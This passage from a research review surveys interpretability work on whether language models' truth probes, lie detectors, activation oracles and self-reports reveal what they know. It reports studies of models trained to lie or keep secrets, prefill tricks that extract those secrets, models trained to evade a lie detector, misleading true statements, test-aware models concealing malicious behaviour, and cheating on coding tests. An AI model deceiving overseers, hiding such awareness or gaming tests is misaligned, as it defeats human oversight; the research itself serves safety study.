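Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role in the conversation and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. They base this on two further experiments. In one, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the other, the model had supposedly written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and the readings hardly moved. If they are right, their direction tracks what is true according to the current speaker, at least on the topic at hand, so it doesn't separate what the model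 knows from what the speaker it is playing would call true.

They tested few conversations. They also read the activations just after the model had been given an answer, so they can't say whether the direction influences what the model says. The correct answers to some questions about a model's consciousness are unclear, which is partly why they included the chakras. Still, the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in one with 4 billion. If that trend continues, probes tested on small models may be less reliable on large ones.

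*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more direct test. Three models played characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and people reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. The study checked whether eight published probes would flag the false ones. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers both came from the same character. That comparison is the important one because, if all the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant, a probe can succeed by recognising the conspiracy theorist.

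Von Klinski and colleagues think the remedy is training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties. Lampinen and colleagues' results with opposite day suggest that such data may need many kinds of example, since a probe that works when a model says false things for one reason may not work when the reason is different.

### Models that keep secrets

A character who believes something false isn't hiding anything. Other researchers have trained models to conceal what they know, which is closer to the case that worried Flint. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeper:

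- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One receives an extra instruction in a simple code, follows it, and refuses to reveal it.
- One gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. For example, they gave the third model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, which the question didn't reveal. Then a smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

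Some of these techniques read the activations. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. These techniques generally helped the auditor. Activations from the original model, before it learned the secret, did not help except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

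But it worked better to write the start of a message and have the model continue it. The researchers started the model's reply with "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's next message, starting from "Yes, it's:". For the coded instruction and the user's gender, these methods let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time. The second method works by changing the speaker. The model had learned that the assistant must not reveal the secret, but it apparently hadn't learned that the user must not know it. This fits the idea that different characters draw on a shared store of facts.

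Reading the activations did worse because a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret, so the activations may not contain it at that moment. The model still has the knowledge in its parameters. If a probe finds nothing, this may mean only that the question didn't require the fact.

These tests separate the information a model uses from what it says about itself. They reveal less about truth, because "gold" is the secret word only in the sense that the model acts as if it were. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, went further and built 13 models that believe the opposite of what they say. Evidence for the hidden beliefs appeared in the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and the beliefs also carried over to new tasks.

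Cooney tested four lie detectors. When a prompt told a model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities got much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Even that score overstates how well the judge works, because these models' beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

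Reading a model's activations doesn't always work better than asking it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on its Alignment Science Blog that asking a model whether its own earlier statements were truthful gave an AUROC of 0.82, even for lies the company had trained the model to tell. Its best result, 0.88, came from asking the same question of a model that had also been trained to be honest. Truth probes were among the other methods it tried. In contrast, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers to factual questions better than asking did, but their models had not been trained to deceive. Anthropic's models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when questioned later, which probably made asking more effective.

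A model might also evade detection. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, and a model trained to evade that method. It recommends using the method as one signal among several. A model can also deceive without saying anything false. If a thief came through the floor, a model asked whether the diamond is safe might reply that nobody has opened the vault door today. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements.

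### Models trained to explain activations

A probe is trained to answer one fixed question, while the reporter in the SmartVault was supposed to answer any question people could ask. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar to that reporter, a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

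An oracle starts out as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a few placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. At an early layer, the researchers add one of the other model's activation vectors $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so that activations from different layers aren't too large or too small for the oracle to use. The oracle is then trained on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the instructions a model was given, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words that came before or after the activations it receives.

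Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets, though none of the oracles had been trained on activations from a model with a secret. When asked a single question, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used activations. For the coded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the earlier technique 52%. On three of four kinds of test, some of which used models trained to give bad advice, the oracles did at least as well as the best earlier method, whether or not that method used activations.

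When an oracle answers correctly, it isn't always clear where the answer came from. Suppose we give it another model's activations from "Paris is in Spain" and ask whether the statement is true. It might find that the other model represents the statement as false. Or it might reconstruct the words from the activations and then use its own knowledge of geography, which is the same as the other model's because the oracle began as a copy of it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Part of the standard training rewards reconstruction, since the oracle has to predict the words that came before the activations. The paper reports some improvement from better training conversations and from using several layers at once, but says larger gains will probably come from a better version of the prediction task.

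The secret word is a fairly good test in this respect, because it comes from the examined model's extra training and doesn't appear in the text. The coded instruction is a weaker test, since an oracle that reconstructed the code might be able to decode it without using the examined model's activations.

The oracles also have the reporter's original problem. Their training includes the question "Is this statement true?", with answers taken from existing datasets that people can check, so a direct translator and a human simulator would both get these right. The tests with secrets don't distinguish between the two, because well-informed people have no view about what a secret word is. Distinguishing them would require giving an oracle activations from a model that had worked out something its trainers got wrong.

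*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, instead of a separate reader, to report what the first persona leaves out. The second persona has direct access to the model's states, so activations don't have to be copied to it. But its answers are the model's own statements about itself, and a persona can learn what such statements usually sound like without consulting any internal state.

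## Whether a model's own reports reflect its internal states

A language model can talk fluently about its own thinking even if it has no access to its activations, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. One of the six steps it listed was reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that it was most likely mimicking human writers.

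### Three kinds of report

Suppose we ask a model who makes the Volvo B58. It answers "Volvo Buses", says it is 80% sure, and explains that it considered BMW's B58 engine but ruled it out. We can look up the company's name. To check the 80%, we need many answers given with the same confidence, and about 80% of them should be right. The explanation is a claim about what happened inside the model, so we can check it only by examining or changing the activations. A model could get the name right, estimate well how likely it is to be right, and still make up the explanation.

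Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured two kinds of confidence. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer at all. The researchers usually computed it with a small classifier added on top of the model. If 30 of 100 sampled answers to a question are right, the ideal P(IK) is 0.3. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reviews this work and reports that larger models' probabilities were reasonably accurate when the answer options came in the right format, and that models could learn to predict whether they knew an answer.

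But a model can judge its confidence well without examining its own state. It might have learned that questions about obscure buses are usually hard, and anyone who read the question could make the same guess. Lindsey also describes a model that seemed to use one mechanism to recognise familiar names and a separate one to retrieve facts about them. Such a model might claim to know something just because the name was familiar.

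### Conditions for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. If a model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, these become about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. An older Gemini model that wasn't told its temperature correctly estimated that it was low because its replies had been consistent and unsurprising. They accept cases like this as minimal introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report.

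Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, meaning that the system's way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with equal or less computation.

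Lindsey sets two further conditions. The state must not influence the report through the model's own output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. For each condition, the table gives an example of a report that fails it.

| Condition | A report that fails it |
|---|---|
| The report is accurate | A model says it read its poem aloud |
| The state causes the report | A model says it is a transformer because it learned to say so in training |
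| The influence doesn't pass through the model's output | A model works out its temperature from text it has written |
| An outsider couldn't do as well as cheaply | A model guesses its own temperature no better than another model does |
| The model represents being in the state | Someone stimulates a model to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

The comparison with an outsider tests whether we gain anything by asking the model. The result could change even if the model stayed the same, for example if somebody invented a probe that needed fewer resources.

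Song and colleagues tested the temperature example on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and sometimes asked for a "factual" or "crazy" sentence. The model then had to say whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Other models judged the same sentences no worse than the model that had written them, and no model did better than chance.

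### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know more about how it tends to behave than about its settings. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. This doesn't conflict with Garrabrant's proof that an embedded agent can't know its own action, because the model is predicting what it would do in a separate run.

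In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in models' knowledge of language, the kind people use to judge whether a sentence sounds right. According to Lindsey's summary, they found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would suggest. A woman might likewise predict her twin sister's taste in films without access to her sister's mind.

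Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting its own answers, it might not be introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its answer to a question by processing the question as if someone had asked it and reporting the result. This would count as privileged access because other models would process the question differently, but the model wouldn't need any representation of how it works.

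In another experiment that Lindsey describes, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This is good evidence that training can give a model accurate knowledge of itself. But Singh and colleagues note that the models may be drawing on something they stored during training rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them.

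*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests meant to separate real self-modelling from inferences that an outsider could make. It concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies without special training. It also finds that this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks, so a model that predicts one kind of behaviour well may not predict another.

### When the question gives the answer away

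Some experiments ask a model to report a property that researchers have measured from its activations. In one study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers gave models text that contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, "Paris" and "Rome", and for each answer sorted the cases into three groups by strength. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to predict which group a new case belonged to. The researchers took success as a sign that the model could introspect on its beliefs.

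Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task. The classifiers were given only the model's initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any context had been processed. When predicting how strongly the model favoured the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and the classifier 50%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something simple, such as how common the names are. The models could have done as well without drawing on any belief, though this doesn't prove that they took the same shortcut.

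In a similar experiment, Llama models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations as they read sentences about right and wrong. Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they still described a direction in the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

### Putting a concept into the activations

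Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. To find a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

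$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, and correctly named the concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't simply notice what it had been writing about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 also didn't say "yes" more often when the same vectors were injected during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so the injections weren't just making it agreeable.

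In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. The model was apparently checking a trace of its earlier state, as introspection requires. Its report therefore had the right sort of cause, but it was wrong because Lindsey had planted the trace.

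Other researchers have repeated the injection test on models whose parameters are public. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They also tested a version of it after removing a direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests.

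| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

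The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the layers and strengths differ and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies.

### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald looked at cases where the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. If a model could partly detect the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. But 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. In another test, they made the model write the concept's name before asking it the question. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose only from 22.7% to 34.1%. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then work out or guess what it is by other means.

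The answers to their control questions are also a reason for some caution about detection itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it detected a feeling of having hands, and in 16.3% it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often than that to the real question, which was about thoughts injected into Qwen itself. At many other layers, though, it said "yes" about another model's injected thoughts as often as about its own.

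*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can retain the injected concept itself. The experimenters removed the injection before questioning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then had it choose the concept by number from a freshly shuffled list. Its choices carried information about the concept, even though a tendency to say related words wouldn't help it pick the right number. The paper acknowledges that a general sense of something wrong and a lingering trace of the concept could together explain this.

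Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects an injected concept. Some features in the layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress features in later layers that would otherwise produce the default answer, "No". Naming the concept mostly depends on different mechanisms in later layers. Before its later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

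This training may also have made models too reluctant to say "yes". Macar and colleagues suggest that learning to refuse requests also teaches a model to deny having thoughts, which would explain why Gemma detected many more injections without the refusal direction. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it can't access the state it was asked about.

### What the models detect

Injecting a concept into a model's activations makes its state unusual, so a model that says "someone altered my activations" may be detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had done well at telling injections from ordinary trials, but they often mistook these prompt-only trials for injections. When the researchers added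 "the text was manipulated" as an answer option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed this test might not be introspecting in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold. It would respond to a real internal change, but nothing in it would represent the model's own states. To distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring, we would need evidence about the mechanism as well as the answers. The rule might still be useful as an alarm, but it would be a poor reason to trust the model's reports about its beliefs.

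Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how much a model has to do to succeed at a related task. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
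|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The change left a readable trace even in a network with random parameters, so a model that learns to report the change's location may only be picking up a very easily detected signal. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% when the researchers altered the first layer to 37.7% when they altered a layer slightly further on.

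It's unclear how to apply Song and colleagues' definition to this result. The model has privileged access compared with someone who sees only the text, who can't do the task because the text is the same whichever sentence the researchers alter. Someone with a linear probe can do better than the model, and the probe takes almost no computation beyond running the model. But the probe needed 288 labelled examples, and Song and colleagues exclude outsiders with special knowledge of the situation, which might include those labels. Anyone who has the activations and suitable labels would do better with a probe than by asking the model.

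Training might make a model's reports of its internal states more reliable. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something correlated with it rather than on the signal itself. The paper also found that this is less likely when the model is trained on examples in which researchers have changed the signal directly.

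### Representations a model can put into words

In experiments with injections, the researchers choose the state and the model tries to report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which of a model's own states it is able to report, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measure how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

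$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position where its effect is measured. Combining this with the model's output step gives a direction in the activations for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to say "soccer", now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is ready to say whatever the current conversation is about. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. We can call what they account for the verbalizable part of the activations.

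The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it said "soccer". When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said "rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors, like those Lindsey used, into a verbalizable part and a remainder. Swapping only the verbalizable part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, which was about 93% of the vector, did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the remainder from influencing the verbalizable part in later layers.

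Directions chosen for their effect on words would be expected to affect what the model says, but these also affected reasoning that the model never put into words. When completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represented "spider" internally and answered "8". When that internal representation was swapped for "ant", it answered "6".

Other tasks didn't depend on the verbalizable part. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In another, it read text with lines of a fixed width, and they replaced every line length in the forties with one in the sixties.

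| What the model had to do | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | Correct width | Same width |

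A model can use information without having it in a form it can report. While the model was only continuing the text, line lengths didn't appear in the verbalizable part of its internal state, although it must have been tracking them. They appeared when the researchers asked a question that required them. A model may therefore be using information it doesn't mention, and we may need to ask the right question before it can report it.

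The swaps also show that a report can have the right kind of internal cause and still misdescribe what the model is doing. After the language swap, the model said the passage was in French while continuing it in Spanish. Its answer correctly reflected one of its internal states, but a different state was guiding its writing. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, and it isn't known how often such conflicts arise naturally. If they do, even a sincere answer to "What do you believe?" might not reveal what drives the model's behaviour.

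The method finds only concepts that the model can express with a single word or word fragment. Christiano and colleagues worried that parts of a predictor's computation might not match any concept people would recognise. Gurnee and colleagues' results don't settle whether a model could learn to report those parts. They do suggest that a model can't easily describe most of what it represents, so researchers would need other tools to read the rest, such as probes or models trained to explain activations.

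A model may also leave out things it could say. During some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the verbalizable part, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had previously concealed. Reading the verbalizable part directly can therefore reveal some of what a model could say but doesn't.

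### Rewarding confessions

Training might teach a model not to report behaviour it could report. If training rewards only the main answer, admitting to a broken rule could lower the reward. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes OpenAI's attempt to remove this incentive. After completing a task, the model writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions and policies, and training rewards the confession separately from the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and found that the confessions could reveal deceptive behaviour that the main answers concealed. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reports that OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept.

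Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it cheats by copying the expected results into the program. A grader then reads the model's report on whether it cheated, and gives the report a reward of 1 if it seems honest and 0 if it doesn't. If the grader would notice the cheating only 5% of the time without help, a model that denies cheating gets an average reward of 0.95. If the model confesses and identifies the line with the copied results, the grader can check that line and give a reward of 1. Confessing is therefore the better strategy, even though the grader would usually have missed the cheating. The method has this advantage because confirming a confession is often much easier than discovering the problem.

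The advantage disappears when the grader can't check the claim even after reading it. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor inferred that the diamond was a fake, but the model reported that it was safe. If the grader can't inspect the diamond or tell what the predictor inferred, the confession "I knew it was gone" looks no better supported than "I had no reason to doubt it". The reward then depends on which one the grader finds more believable, so training could favour a human simulator again. Separating the two rewards removes a reason to hide the truth but doesn't help the grader recognise it.

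A model trained on confessions that people can check might also become honest about things they can't check. Anthropic found encouraging evidence of this when it questioned an honesty-trained model about lies it had learned to tell. But this relies on the same hope as training a reporter on easy questions, and it has the same problem.

Many confessions also don't require introspection. If a model copied the test results into its program, another model could see this by reading the program. A confession about why the model did it, or whether it knew this was wrong, is a claim about its internal state, and graders find these claims hardest to check.

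### Written reasoning as a report

The reasoning in a model's chain of thought can also serve as a report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on confessions, offers some preliminary comparisons with monitoring this reasoning. Unlike a confession written after the work is done, the reasoning can be part of the work. If a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, it has to write down some of the intermediate results, and anyone can read them.

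A model can do shorter calculations without writing out the steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only the answer, 49. The intermediate results, 21 and then 42, appeared at successive layers in the verbalizable part of its internal state. If the model had written an explanation afterwards, it could have described these steps or another method that gives the same answer. Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they calculate.

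Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about the steps a model has to write down than about steps it can do without writing them down. It can still be very useful. When Cooney tested lie detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, only the detector that used their written reasoning did well. However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.
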